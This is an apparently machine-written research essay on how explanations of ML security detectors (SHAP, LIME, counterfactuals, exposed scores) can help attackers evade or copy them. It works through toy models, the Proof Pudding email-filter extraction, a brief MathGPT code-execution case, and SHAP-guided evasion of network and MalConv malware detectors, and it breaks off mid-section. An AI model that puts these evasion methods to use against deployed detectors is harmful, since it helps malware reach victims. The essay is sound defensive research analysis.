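# Explanations as an Attack Surface for Security Classifiers

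## How security detectors explain their verdicts, and who sees the explanation

A security detector is a program that labels a file, a network flow or a message as malicious or benign. Antivirus products, email filters and network intrusion detection systems all contain detectors. Many vendors now build them by training a machine learning classifier on a large set of labelled examples instead of writing every rule by hand. The classifier outputs a numerical score, but an analyst deciding whether to take away a colleague's laptop needs more than that, so vendors and researchers add an explanation of the verdict. The explanation may be a ranked list of the features behind the score, a highlighted section of the file, or a description of what would have to change for the file to pass. The malware's author can use the same information. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider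 can reach into it or learn something from it, and a line of research now treats the explanation as one of those points.

### From a file to a verdict

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a vendor typically builds a malware detector. The training files come from threat feeds, which are streams of files that users, including attackers, upload to shared platforms. A pool of existing antivirus engines labels each file, and good detection takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. A feature extractor then turns each file into a list of numbers. Static analysis reads the file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs it in a virtual machine and records what it does. Many commercial products rely on static features because they allow a program to be checked before it first runs. Detectors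 for network traffic classify flows, the packets that two machines exchange over one connection, using features such as duration and protocol.

The classifier combines the features into a score. In the simplest design, each feature has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the bias. This score, called the logit, can be any real number $z$, and the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. The vendor picks a threshold, and anything at or above it counts as malicious. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more innocent files.

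A detector with four yes/no features is small enough to work by hand:

$$z = 2.0A + 1.5B - 1.0C + 0.5D - 1.5$$

The classifier labels a sample malicious when $z$ is 0 or more. Feature C has a negative weight, so it is more common in legitimate software. Take a sample with A, B and D but not C, written (1,1,0,1). Its logit is 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 2.5, which gives a malicious probability of about 0.92. Suppose also that A is the harmful part of the sample, such as a routine that encrypts a victim's documents. An attacker cannot remove A without giving up the attack.

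The detector computes on the vector (1,1,0,1), but the attacker has to deliver a working file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of vectors the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. A function called the feature mapping converts objects to vectors, but for software it usually can't be inverted. Different programs can produce the same vector, and some vectors match no program. An attacker who knows which vector would pass still has to find a file that produces it, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

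That file has to meet four conditions in Pierazzi and colleagues' scheme. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, the file must still do what it did before, it must look plausible to a human inspector, and the changes must survive preprocessing such as the removal of dead code. Changing one feature also tends to change others, called side-effect features. For example, to switch on C in the toy detector, an attacker might have to add a library that also switches on D.

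Network flow features must obey certain rules. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*: a maximum can never fall below the mean, nor the mean below the minimum, and flags that exist only in TCP must be zero for other protocols. How much protection these rules give is disputed. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that such attacks are not yet practical, and that existing attacks on real packets did not include a check that the altered traffic still did harm. The gap between changing a feature vector and changing the real object looks narrower for Android apps. Pierazzi and colleagues, working with about 170,000 apps, evaded both Drebin, a well-known linear malware detector, and a hardened version of it,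 and needed a few minutes per app on average. The difficulty of turning a changed vector into a working attack therefore varies, and a result obtained on vectors alone does not establish that an attacker could do it.

### Attributions

An attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the detector's score. *Position* (Li and Gadyatskaya, 2024) gives the example of an Android app for which an explainer assigns 0.8 to SEND_SMS, the permission to send text messages, and 0.2 to a call that opens a web connection. These are local explanations, which concern one verdict, whereas a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs.

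The best-known way to compute attributions comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To decide what one employee deserves, look at how much the profit rises when she joins each possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the rises. Put features in place of employees and the detector's score in place of profit, and the average is the feature's Shapley value:

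$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ runs over every group of features that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the gain in score from adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average gain from adding $i$ over all orderings.

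Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into SHAP, now the standard method. SHAP values are additive: the attributions, added to a base value, give the model's output exactly. The base value is the output to expect when no feature of the input is known. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions has this property together with two others. A feature absent from the input gets zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, its attribution does not fall. (Absence here is a matter of the explainer's bookkeeping. A yes/no feature whose value is 0 can still receive an attribution.)

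In a linear model the gain from adding a feature is the same in every ordering, and the sum collapses to the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. With average values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the toy detector gives:

| Feature | Weight | Average | Value in sample | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| B | +1.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 |
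| C | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 × −0.5 = 0.5 |
| D | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The base value is the logit at the averages: 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 1.5 = −0.75. Adding the four attributions gives 2.5, as it should. (The corollary for linear models in Lundberg and Lee prints the bias as the base value. That would be −1.5 here, and the sum would come out wrong; their general definition gives −0.75.)

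In the table, C has a positive attribution although the sample lacks it. C lowers the score when present, so its absence counts against the file. An attribution measures a feature's effect relative to the average file, while an attacker cares about the effect of changing the feature. Adding C would lower the logit by 1.0, not by its attribution of 0.5, and removing B would lower it by 1.5, not 0.9.

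Computing $v(S)$ also requires a choice, because a classifier cannot run with a feature missing and the explainer must substitute a value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result holds only once that choice is fixed. Chen and colleagues compare the two usual options. Marginal Shapley values use substitutes drawn from the data as a whole, as in the table. Conditional Shapley values use only substitutes consistent with the features already present, which spreads credit over correlated features, including some that the model never uses. In one of their examples, body mass index receives high conditional importance in a mortality model that doesn't use it, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. An attacker who changed only an unused feature like this would not change the score.

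Computing the formula directly is infeasible for a real detector, because even forty features have over a trillion subsets. Faster exact methods exist for linear and tree models, while general-purpose methods estimate the values by sampling.

LIME, the other common method, works by imitation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the input, run each through the model and fit a small linear model to the results. The fit minimises

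$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output for a copy $z$, $g(z')$ is the linear model's output for the same copy (described by which parts of the original it keeps), and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original input $x$. A cap on the number of features keeps the list short enough to read. The resulting coefficients are the explanation, and they hold only in the neighbourhood of $x$.

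LIME, fitted to the toy detector's logit with a constant term, would return 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for D. These are the detector's own weights, which differ from the SHAP values. C would not appear, because the 2016 scheme makes altered copies only by removing parts of the original. Both methods can also query the model on inputs that could not exist, such as the impossible flows El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe, and the model's outputs on those inputs can affect the explanation.

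### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

A saliency map marks the parts of an input to which the model's output is most sensitive, typically as a heat map over an image. The usual method takes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input value changes, so it requires a model that has one, such as a neural network. For the toy detector's logit, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every file.

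A counterfactual explanation explains a verdict by giving a slightly altered input that would have received a different one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea into debates on automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues use the example of a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan on £45,000. Their ideal counterfactual is the "closest possible world" with the other outcome, the one that changes as little as possible. They add that the closest one is not always the most helpful, since people can't change some variables.

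The toy detector has the same problem. No single change makes the sample benign; dropping A alone still leaves a logit of 0.5. Only two pairs of changes work. Dropping A and B gives a logit of −1.0, and dropping A and adding C gives −0.5. Dropping B and adding C gives exactly 0, which still counts as malicious. Both of the nearest counterfactuals therefore remove A, the one feature the attacker has to keep.

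### What an attacker might want

Evasion means altering a malicious input at the time of use so that the detector classifies it as benign. The altered input is an adversarial example, which is any input deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained detector makes the errors the attacker wants. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a learned weakness that has no effect until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. Severi and colleagues note that attackers can upload files to threat feeds but antivirus engines assign the labels, so poisoning through these feeds has to be clean-label, meaning that the attacker supplies samples without controlling their labels.

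Model extraction means rebuilding a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers to queries. The attacker often trains a surrogate model, which stands in for the target detector and can be probed in private. (The explanation literature also uses "surrogate" for the small linear model that LIME fits.) In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) describe why an explanation gives such an attacker more information than a label alone. An attribution shows which features mattered, a gradient can reveal local parameters, and a counterfactual locates a point on the far side of the decision boundary.

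### Who receives the explanation

Explanations may go to the vendor's engineers, a customer's analysts, the person whose file the product blocked, users of public scanning portals, and programs that query those portals through an API. These recipients get quite different information, and much of it is not an attribution in the strict sense.

Engineers want to know whether a detector relies on sensible features or on accidents of the training data, but research has done less for them than for analysts. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of explainable machine learning in security, classed 58 per cent of the studies it reviewed as helping a model's users and only 22.3 per cent as supporting its designers. Malware analysts may get explanation by example. For example, a model from the security company WithSecure returns five similar samples with its verdict on a Windows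 program, according to *From similarity to attribution* (Franko, Tuominen and colleagues).

How much detail a customer's analysts see can depend on the licence. Sophos gives buyers of XDR (extended detection and response), its set of investigation tools, a "Machine learning analysis" page that compares a file's attributes with those of millions of known good and known bad files. In Sophos' *example threat graph walkthrough*, the deep-learning detector flags a program only as ML/PE-A, and customers without XDR see a single tab of process details. ReversingLabs translates its static analysis findings into readable indicators of what the code does. One ransomware report highlights the indicators most relevant to the classification: the program lists, reads and modifies files, and makes heavy use of cryptography. ReversingLabs also shows why an indicator appears. These are the vendors' own descriptions,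 and they do not establish how closely the display matches the classifier's calculations.

Wachter and colleagues want everyone subject to an automated decision to get a counterfactual explanation, whether or not the law requires it. That would include a developer whose harmless installer is blocked because it resembles malware. Explanations in malware detection have so far served such people poorly. Li and Gadyatskaya observe that these explanations usually consist of system calls and similar technical features, which mean little to a non-expert, and they knew of no systematic user study of explainable malware detection.

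VirusTotal, for example, is a public portal that runs a submitted file or web address past many partner engines. API clients receive VirusTotal's *analyses object*, which lists each engine's result in categories such as "malicious", "suspicious" or "undetected" without giving reasons. VirusTotal's *crowdsourced_yara_results* provides some explanation by returning the name, author and description of every matching rule written in YARA, a language for writing patterns that identify malware.

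In 2023 VirusTotal added Code Insight, a tool that explains code in ordinary language, and a few months later it opened a programme for outside AI engines (VirusTotal, 2023). One of these engines examines Chrome extensions and gives a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, which subscribers can search on (VirusTotal, 2025). VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced another for Visual Studio Code extensions. TechSpot's *VirusTotal can now scan and analyze potentially malicious scripts using AI* reported that Code Insight at launch used only the file's content, without the antivirus results. Its text therefore described what the code did, not why any detector had flagged it. An attacker who reads such a description of his own file learns little new, whereas he can learn something about the detector from an attribution.

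An attacker can belong to any of these audiences, since he may hold a customer's licence or upload a file like anyone else. Nadeem and colleagues note that ordinary users and adversaries use explanations in much the same way, but with opposite intentions. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask anyone describing an attack to name three parties separately: the caller who requests the explanation, the person whose record it concerns, and the adversary. One person can be all three, as when a malware author scans his own file. But the adversary may also have no part in the request, because he can steal a report from someone else instead of using a service that returns explanations on demand.

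## What an explanation adds to what an attacker already has

A malware author who receives an explanation of the verdict on his own file already knows a good deal. He wrote the file, he has the verdict, and he can usually submit another version and see what happens. The explanation should worry a defender only if it lets him do better than that. Oksuz and colleagues call the improvement marginal leakage. They define it as the success of an attack with the explanation minus the success of the same attack without it:

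$$\Delta_{XAI} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

$A$ is the attacker and $M$ measures how well he does. The ordinary output $o$ is the label or score, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is whatever else he knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries he can make. Everything except $e$ must be the same in both terms. If $M$ measures an error, the sign flips.

By this definition, an explanation belongs to a detector's attack surface when the difference is above zero for some goal an attacker might have. Oksuz and colleagues apply the formula to model extraction, membership inference and the reconstruction of private inputs, but it works equally well for evasion, where $M$ could be the share of malicious files that pass within ten submissions. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, divides the attack surface into attacks that explanations assist and attacks on the explanations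 themselves, where the attacker falsifies what the analyst sees. Marginal leakage covers only the first kind, because it measures the help an attacker gets from reading an explanation.

The toy detector from the previous section shows how much depends on the second term. The attacker has the sample (1,1,0,1) and must keep A, so he can change only B, C and D, which gives seven altered versions. Only (1,0,1,0) passes, with a logit of −0.5. Suppose he knows that the detector is linear but doesn't know its weights. If he sees only labels and tries the seven versions in random order, he needs four submissions on average. If he also sees the SHAP attributions, he learns that all four are positive, which in a linear model with yes/no features means that flipping any feature lowers the score. He then flips B, C and D together and passes on the first attempt, three fewer submissions than the average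 without the explanation.

An attacker without an explanation might change everything he can at once. He would then evade the classifier on the first attempt, just as an attacker with an explanation would, so the explanation adds nothing over that baseline. With thousands of features, changing so much at once would normally break the file. The choice of baseline still matters in real experiments, though, because a weak one makes the explanation look more dangerous than it is.

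### Why few experiments isolate it

Many attack papers can't supply the second term because they change something else along with the explanation, such as the optimiser, the query strategy or the design of the surrogate model. Researchers trying to show that an attack works presumably want its strongest version, so they have little reason to test each change separately. Oksuz and colleagues cite a membership inference attack by Liu and colleagues, whose own tests showed that a version without explanations also improved substantially on older attacks. Part of the gain came from a new way of querying the model. Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a model extraction study, training surrogates with and without explanations under the same design. The explanations added between 1.25 and 9.25 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the image dataset.

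Query counts cause a further problem. When a service computes SHAP or LIME for a customer, one request can set off many evaluations of the model on the server. Suppose the toy detector's service returns the logit. The attacker submits the original sample and then four copies with one feature changed in each:

| Submission | Logit | Weight it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,1) | 2.5 | |
| (0,1,0,1) | 0.5 | A: +2.0 |
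| (1,0,0,1) | 1.0 | B: +1.5 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 1.5 | C: −1.0 |
| (1,1,0,0) | 2.0 | D: +0.5 |

The differences give him every weight, and subtraction gives him the bias of −1.5. One request for a saliency map would have given him the same weights. The explanation therefore helps greatly if he can make only one request, but adds nothing if he can make five. If the experimenter counts the server's evaluations instead of the attacker's requests, the explanation may have no advantage even at the start. Oksuz and colleagues want papers to state which they count and to plot an extraction attack's success against the number of queries, since a single final figure can't show whether the explanation saved ten queries or millions.

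### What "black-box" leaves out

Security papers usually call attackers white-box if they know the model's internals and black-box if they can only query it. For explanations, these terms confuse what the attacker knows about the model with what the interface returns. An attacker who gets only a label is black-box, and so is one who gets the full gradient, as long as the vendor keeps the parameters secret. The gradient may still reveal those parameters, as it does for the toy detector. A defence that works against the label-only attacker may be useless against the one who gets gradients, though papers may call both black-box.

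Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by six items: the attacker's goal, his knowledge of the model, the prediction output, the way he obtains the explanation (the "acquisition path"), his other data, and his queries. They find five acquisition paths in the 25 studies they review.

- Target-released: the attacker sends a query and the service returns the explanation with its answer.
- Attacker-derived: the service returns no explanation, so the attacker makes one, for example by running LIME on the scores or by training a surrogate and explaining that.
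- Secondary disclosure: someone else requests the explanation for a legitimate purpose, and the attacker steals it, intercepts it or finds it after the owner has shared it.
- Privileged access: the attacker uses quantities that normally exist only during training or debugging, such as a measure of how strongly each training record influenced the model.
- Released global artifact: the vendor publishes a simplified model that imitates the whole detector, which anyone can then study without sending the vendor a single query.

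If an attacker can compute an explanation from the classifier's scores, that explanation counts as something he already has, because he can get it whether or not the vendor releases one. Removing the explanation page then only forces him to make more queries. If the service returns only labels, deriving an explanation is harder, so a released one is more valuable to him.

### Six uses of an explanation

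Oksuz and colleagues also name six roles that an explanation can play in an attack. One is the *gradient oracle*, a gradient that reveals the model's parameters. A counterfactual helps with *boundary localization* because it lies just past the decision boundary. In *query guidance*, the attacker uses attributions to choose which features to vary next. In *surrogate supervision*, the attacker trains the surrogate to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its verdicts.

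The remaining two roles concern private data. An explanation provides a *membership statistic* when a number computed from it, such as the variance of the attributions, tends to differ between training records and other records. It is an *inverse representation* when it preserves enough information for an attacker to reconstruct the input.

These six roles are more useful categories than the methods are, because one method can play several roles or fail at the one an attacker needs. Raw gradients are very effective for copying a model, but smoothing them for human readers made them less useful to attackers on one of the harder image datasets. The list has a gap for security detectors because Oksuz and colleagues left evasion and poisoning out of their survey. Evasion mostly needs boundary localization and query guidance, but none of the six roles quite describes choosing the features for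 a backdoor's trigger.

### From a label to a full explanation

One way to compare outputs is to count the bits they carry. An output that can take $N$ values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a label (malicious or benign) carries at most 1. Suppose the detector has 2,351 yes/no features, the number of features in EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs. The name of the top feature then carries at most $\log_2 2351$, or about 11 bits. The table lists these limits next to the results for the toy sample. The last column counts the submissions that an attacker who must keep A makes after the first verdict.

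| Output | Most it can carry | Output for the toy sample | Submissions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 bit | malicious | 4 on average |
| Score with 1,000 levels | 10 bits | 2.5 | 3 |
| Name of top feature | 11 bits | A | 4 on average |
| Counterfactual with two changes | 21 bits | drop A, add C | 2.5 on average |
| Full SHAP vector, 32 bits per feature | 75,000 bits | A 1.6, B 0.9, C 0.5, D 0.25 | 1 |

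With scores, the attacker changes one more feature in each submission and keeps any change that lowers the score. All three changes lower it, and the third submission passes. Learning the top feature doesn't help, even though its name can carry eleven times as many bits as a label, because the feature is A, the harmful part, which the attacker already knew about and has to keep. The counterfactual removes A too, but it also adds C. A service that returns the nearest counterfactual would have removed A alone if that had been enough, so adding C must lower the score, which leaves four versions to try.

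The full vector is the best output here, but this depends on the explanation method. LIME's list for the same sample leaves out C. An attacker who relied on that list would drop B and D, fail with a logit of 0.5, and need a second submission.

The number of bits in an output does limit how much it can help an attacker. An attacker who doesn't receive the output can guess it. If it has $N$ possible values, a random guess is right one time in $N$, and he can then proceed as if he had received it. His chance of success in a single attempt without the output is therefore at least $1/N$ of his chance with it. So a binary label can at most double his chance, and the name of one feature among 2,351 can multiply it by at most 2,351.

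How close an output comes to its limit depends on whether the attacker already knew the content, whether he can act on it, and whether it bears on his goal. Printing each attribution to ten more decimal places would add thousands of bits but hardly help him. In an extraction result that Oksuz and colleagues cite, ten gradient queries brought a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier to 95 per cent accuracy, which took 1,000 queries with labels. The digit images have 784 pixels, so at 32 bits per pixel ten gradients can carry about 250,000 bits, while 1,000 labels with ten possible values carry at most about 3,300. The gradient attack thus needed a hundredth as many queries, but its outputs could carry some 75 times as many bits. Vendors who want to limit what they give away should therefore ask what an output lets an attacker do with the queries he has, and use the bit count only to rule things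 out.

### Three attackers

A malware author who uploads his own sample to a public portal is on the target-released path, but a portal such as VirusTotal gives him mostly labels. A plain-language description of his own code has almost no marginal leakage. He does learn something new from the name of a matching YARA rule, but it concerns a handwritten pattern, not a classifier. If one of the engines began to attach attributions, the leakage could be large, because labels alone are a weak baseline and explanations help most when the attacker makes few submissions. He has a reason to make few, since vendors collect training data from the samples uploaded to the platform.

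A malicious user at a customer organisation starts with more access than the malware author. He may have the product on his own machine, where he can scan files as often as he likes, and he may see explanations for his colleagues' files as well as his own. Nadeem and colleagues criticise security research for this sort of confusion, where a design that provides explanations to users also exposes those explanations to adversaries. Yet the explanations may give this user less additional information than they give the malware author, because he already has so much access.

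MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's own malware models in 2021 without using explanations or having access to the model's internals. The product extracted features on the user's computer and sent them to a classifier in the cloud. The researchers studied the extractor to learn which features the model used, and scanned files to get labels for training a surrogate. Most of the malicious files they altered with the surrogate's help got past the real model. The researchers would have learned little from an attribution that only named features, although numerical scores might have saved them queries.

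An attacker who steals an incident report gets the explanation through the secondary disclosure path, after an analyst has requested it for a file from a victim's computer. He can't choose which inputs the report explains, so query limits don't affect him. The right comparison is with the same report without the explanation. If the report concerns his own malware, the explanation may show him why the classifier flagged it. If he wants information about the victim, the attributions could let him infer the contents of a file he has never seen. But incident reports also tend to include machine and account names in plain text, so he may not need the attributions.

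### Proof Pudding

Detectors sometimes disclose information by accident. In 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security, a company that tests other organisations' defences, noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers, the technical lines that travel with an email and that most readers never open. According to MITRE, the researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a neural network to predict the score from the words of a message, in a project they called Proof Pudding. They then used this copy of the filter to find words that raised or lowered the score, and used the results to write malicious emails that the real filter rated favourably.

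The finding is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes the same sequence of collecting scores, using them to copy the model, and then writing emails that score better. It lists versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 as affected. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the official severity as 3.7 out of 10 (low) on one version of the standard scale and 4.3 (medium) on an older one.

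The case matters here because the filter released no explanation. The headers held scores, which belong to $o$ in the formula, and the researchers derived their own explanation from the copy. The score they used was generally between 1 and 999, so each message could yield about 10 bits, compared with one bit for a sender who saw only whether the message was blocked. Neither MITRE nor NIST reports how well the attack would have worked with that one bit, so nobody can calculate how much the scores added. Email recipients didn't need the scores. MITRE D3FEND's *Discover AI Model Outputs* now defines the general technique as finding outputs, such as class scores, that the system doesn't need in order to work and that its users were never meant to see. A vendor whose product leaks scores has reason to fix that before debating whether to publish attributions.

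### Attacks outside the laboratory

Proof Pudding was an exercise by researchers, and it used scores rather than explanations. There seems to be no documented case of criminals using an explanation that a detector released. In MITRE's catalogue, the 26 case studies numbered 6 to 31 cover events from 2016 to 2025. Nineteen are exercises and seven are incidents, and none describes an attacker using a target's released explanation of a classifier's verdict. The nearest is a 2023 exercise against MathGPT, a website that answered mathematical questions by having a language model write a program. The site displayed the program along with the answer, which helped a researcher to suspect that the site was running whatever code the model wrote. He was right, and he obtained the site's access key for the language model. The program was displayed to help users, as an explanation would be, but MathGPT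 was not a detector and the program did not explain a verdict.

Oksuz and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues tested an attack that reconstructs private inputs from Shapley values on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. This shows that explanations released by a target can be used against it outside toy models, but not that anyone has used them to get malware past a detector.

The lack of incidents is weak evidence that explanations are safe. Few security products have released numerical attributions to outsiders, so attackers have had little to use. An attack that used explanations would also be hard to recognise, since the logs might record that a customer opened an explanation page but not what the customer learned from it.

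## Feature attributions as a guide to evasion

Feature attributions can show an attacker which features pushed a file's score towards malicious, and changing those features should lower the score. The attacker ranks the features, discards those he can't change without breaking the attack, alters some of the rest, and checks the new verdict. Researchers have tried this on detectors of network attacks and Windows malware, and several report that more than 90 per cent of their altered samples evaded detection. In each of these experiments, however, the researchers computed the explanations themselves, which required access that would usually have let them attack the detector without explanations.

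The toy detector shows where the steps can go wrong. The sample (1,1,0,1) has a logit of 2.5, and SHAP ranks its features in the order A, B, C, D. The attacker cannot remove A, because it is the harmful part. Removing B lowers the logit to 1.0, adding C lowers it to 0, and removing D lowers it to −0.5, so the sample passes only after all three changes. Since he has to change every feature he can, the order of the attributions makes no difference, although their signs still help him.

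This is probably common. If a detector has learned to recognise harmful behaviour, the features with the largest attributions will often be the harmful ones, which the attacker needs. He does better against a detector that relies on accidents of its training data, such as which compiler the malware authors happened to use, because he can easily change such features.

### Why a large attribution can be a poor target

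Even for features an attacker can change, a large attribution doesn't guarantee a large effect, because it describes the current score, not the score after a change. Suppose he subtracts the attributions of B, C and D (0.9, 0.5 and 0.25) from the toy detector's logit and gets 0.85. He concludes that he can't evade the detector while keeping A, but changing all three features actually lowers the logit by 3.0.

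Features also interact. Suppose two small detectors each look at features E and F. The first adds 2 to the score if a file has either feature, and the second adds 2 only if it has both. A file with both features gets the same score from each detector and, measured against a file with neither, the same SHAP values of 1 for E and 1 for F. But removing E alone leaves the first detector's score unchanged and lowers the second's by 2. The attacker can't tell from the attributions which detector he faces. Real classifiers contain many such interactions, since learning them is a main reason to use a neural network or a set of decision trees instead of a weighted sum.

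The ranking also depends on what the explainer compares the file with. The toy detector's attributions so far used averages over all files, but an explainer could just as well use averages over known malware:

| Feature | Average, all files | Attribution | Average, malware only | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
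| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

With the malware averages as the baseline, D ranks first, although changing it lowers the logit less than changing any other feature. Both sets of attributions are correct, but one accounts for the difference between this file and a typical file, and the other for the difference between this file and typical malware. An attacker who doesn't know which comparison the vendor chose can easily misread the list.

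The choice of model and explainer affects which features rank highest. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared rankings from different combinations of the two on four public datasets of network traffic. On average, the top-five lists from two combinations shared about two features. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. But when the researchers ran LIME and SHAP on the same neural network with one of the datasets, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.14, so a feature that ranked high with one method tended, if anything, to rank low with the other.

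*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients, have both properties. For models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves. The result applies to algorithmic recourse, among other tasks. Recourse means finding a change to an input that would produce a different decision, which is also what an attacker tries to do.

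The theorems show that attributions can fail, but not how often they fail on real detectors. Bilodeau and colleagues add that for a clearly defined task, evaluating the model many times can work better than a complicated attribution method. An attacker who can submit modified files can already do this.

### A 94 per cent evasion rate

In *When Explanations Help Attackers*, Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026) tested whether SHAP helps an attacker choose what to change in network traffic. Their detector was a convolutional neural network with about 540,000 parameters. They trained it on InSDN, a public dataset recorded on a virtual test network, and merged the dataset's five kinds of attack into one malicious class. The detector takes six values from each of the first ten packets of a flow: length, time since the previous packet, direction, TCP window size (how much data the sender is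 ready to receive), TCP flags and time to live (TTL, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through). On unaltered traffic, its precision and recall were both above 99.9 per cent.

The researchers ran DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, on 100 malicious flows that the detector had classified correctly, and took the median attribution of each of the 60 values. The TTL of the fourth packet ranked highest, followed by the window size and direction of the second packet. The attack then moved each of the three highest-ranked values up or down in whole-number steps, within the limits of the protocol, until the verdict changed, altering only one value per flow. For comparison, a second attack changed up to three randomly chosen values once each.

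Changing the TTL of the second, fourth or fifth packet succeeded on all 100 malicious flows used to calculate the SHAP explanations. The 94 per cent figure comes from a harder test on 100 other malicious flows. Changing the fourth packet's TTL got 94 of these past the detector, and changing the second and third values on the list didn't work on the other six. Random changes succeeded 54 per cent of the time, but the researchers tested them on the original 100 flows, so the 54 and 94 per cent figures come from different samples.

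The two attacks also had unequal numbers of attempts, since the guided attack could check the verdict after each step in changing a value, while the random one got at most three tries per flow. If the tries are independent, 54 per cent success in three tries means about 23 per cent per try, and eleven tries would reach 94 per cent. The real number of tries may be higher if some flows are harder to disguise than others. Still, the explanation seems to have saved the attacker a modest number of attempts on an attack that was already fairly easy.

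An attacker also would not start afresh with every flow. In the random trials, changing the TTL of any one of the second through fifth packets always worked, so an attacker who recorded his attempts would soon find the weakness that SHAP revealed. Attackers have less need for an explanation when a weakness carries over more reliably to new flows.

The random trials also show where the ranking was misleading. Packet direction received 11 to 27 per cent of the total attribution, depending on the type of attack, but changing it never altered the verdict. TCP flags received about 6 per cent at most, yet changing them in the fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth packet always did.

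Mangiacapre and colleagues changed numbers in vectors and kept them within the permitted ranges, but they didn't send altered packets or check that the attacks still did harm. An attacker also doesn't set the TTL of the packets that the victim's machine sends in a two-way flow. The weakness may have more to do with the test network than with attacks in general. Most benign flows in InSDN have a fourth-packet TTL of 128, a common default, and no malicious flow does, probably because of the machines that produced each kind of traffic. Raising the TTL to 128 wasn't enough, however. The attack had to go well beyond 128, so it seems to have worked by giving the detector an unfamiliar value rather than by imitating benign traffic.

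### Choosing where to alter a malware file

Rosenberg and colleagues published an attribution-guided attack on malware detectors in 2020, in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*. Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors*, classify it as a feature-space attack and say it was limited by the difficulty of turning altered vectors back into programs. That description seems inconsistent with the term "end-to-end" in the 2020 title.

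Aryal and colleagues attacked MalConv, a convolutional network that reads up to about two million raw bytes of a program. The inverse feature-mapping problem is milder here because the bytes are the features, although the modified program still has to run. They trained the model to 96 per cent accuracy, computed a DeepSHAP value for every byte of 500 malicious files, and added up the values in each part of the file. They used these totals only to decide where to put new bytes, and chose the bytes by gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient towards a lower malicious score.

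The optional header was the most influential part of the file. Altering an average of 223 bytes there evaded MalConv about 75 per cent of the time, more than altering any other region. But those changes break the program, because Windows needs the header, despite its name, to load it. Changes to the DOS header, which remains mainly for compatibility with old systems and can often be changed without breaking the program, succeeded only 9 per cent of the time.

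The researchers then looked inside the four main sections of the file, using a method designed to keep the program working. They put the new bytes in one of three blocks of 4,096 bytes: the one with the lowest SHAP total (ignoring signs), the first one in the section, or the one with the highest total. The evasion rates were as follows:

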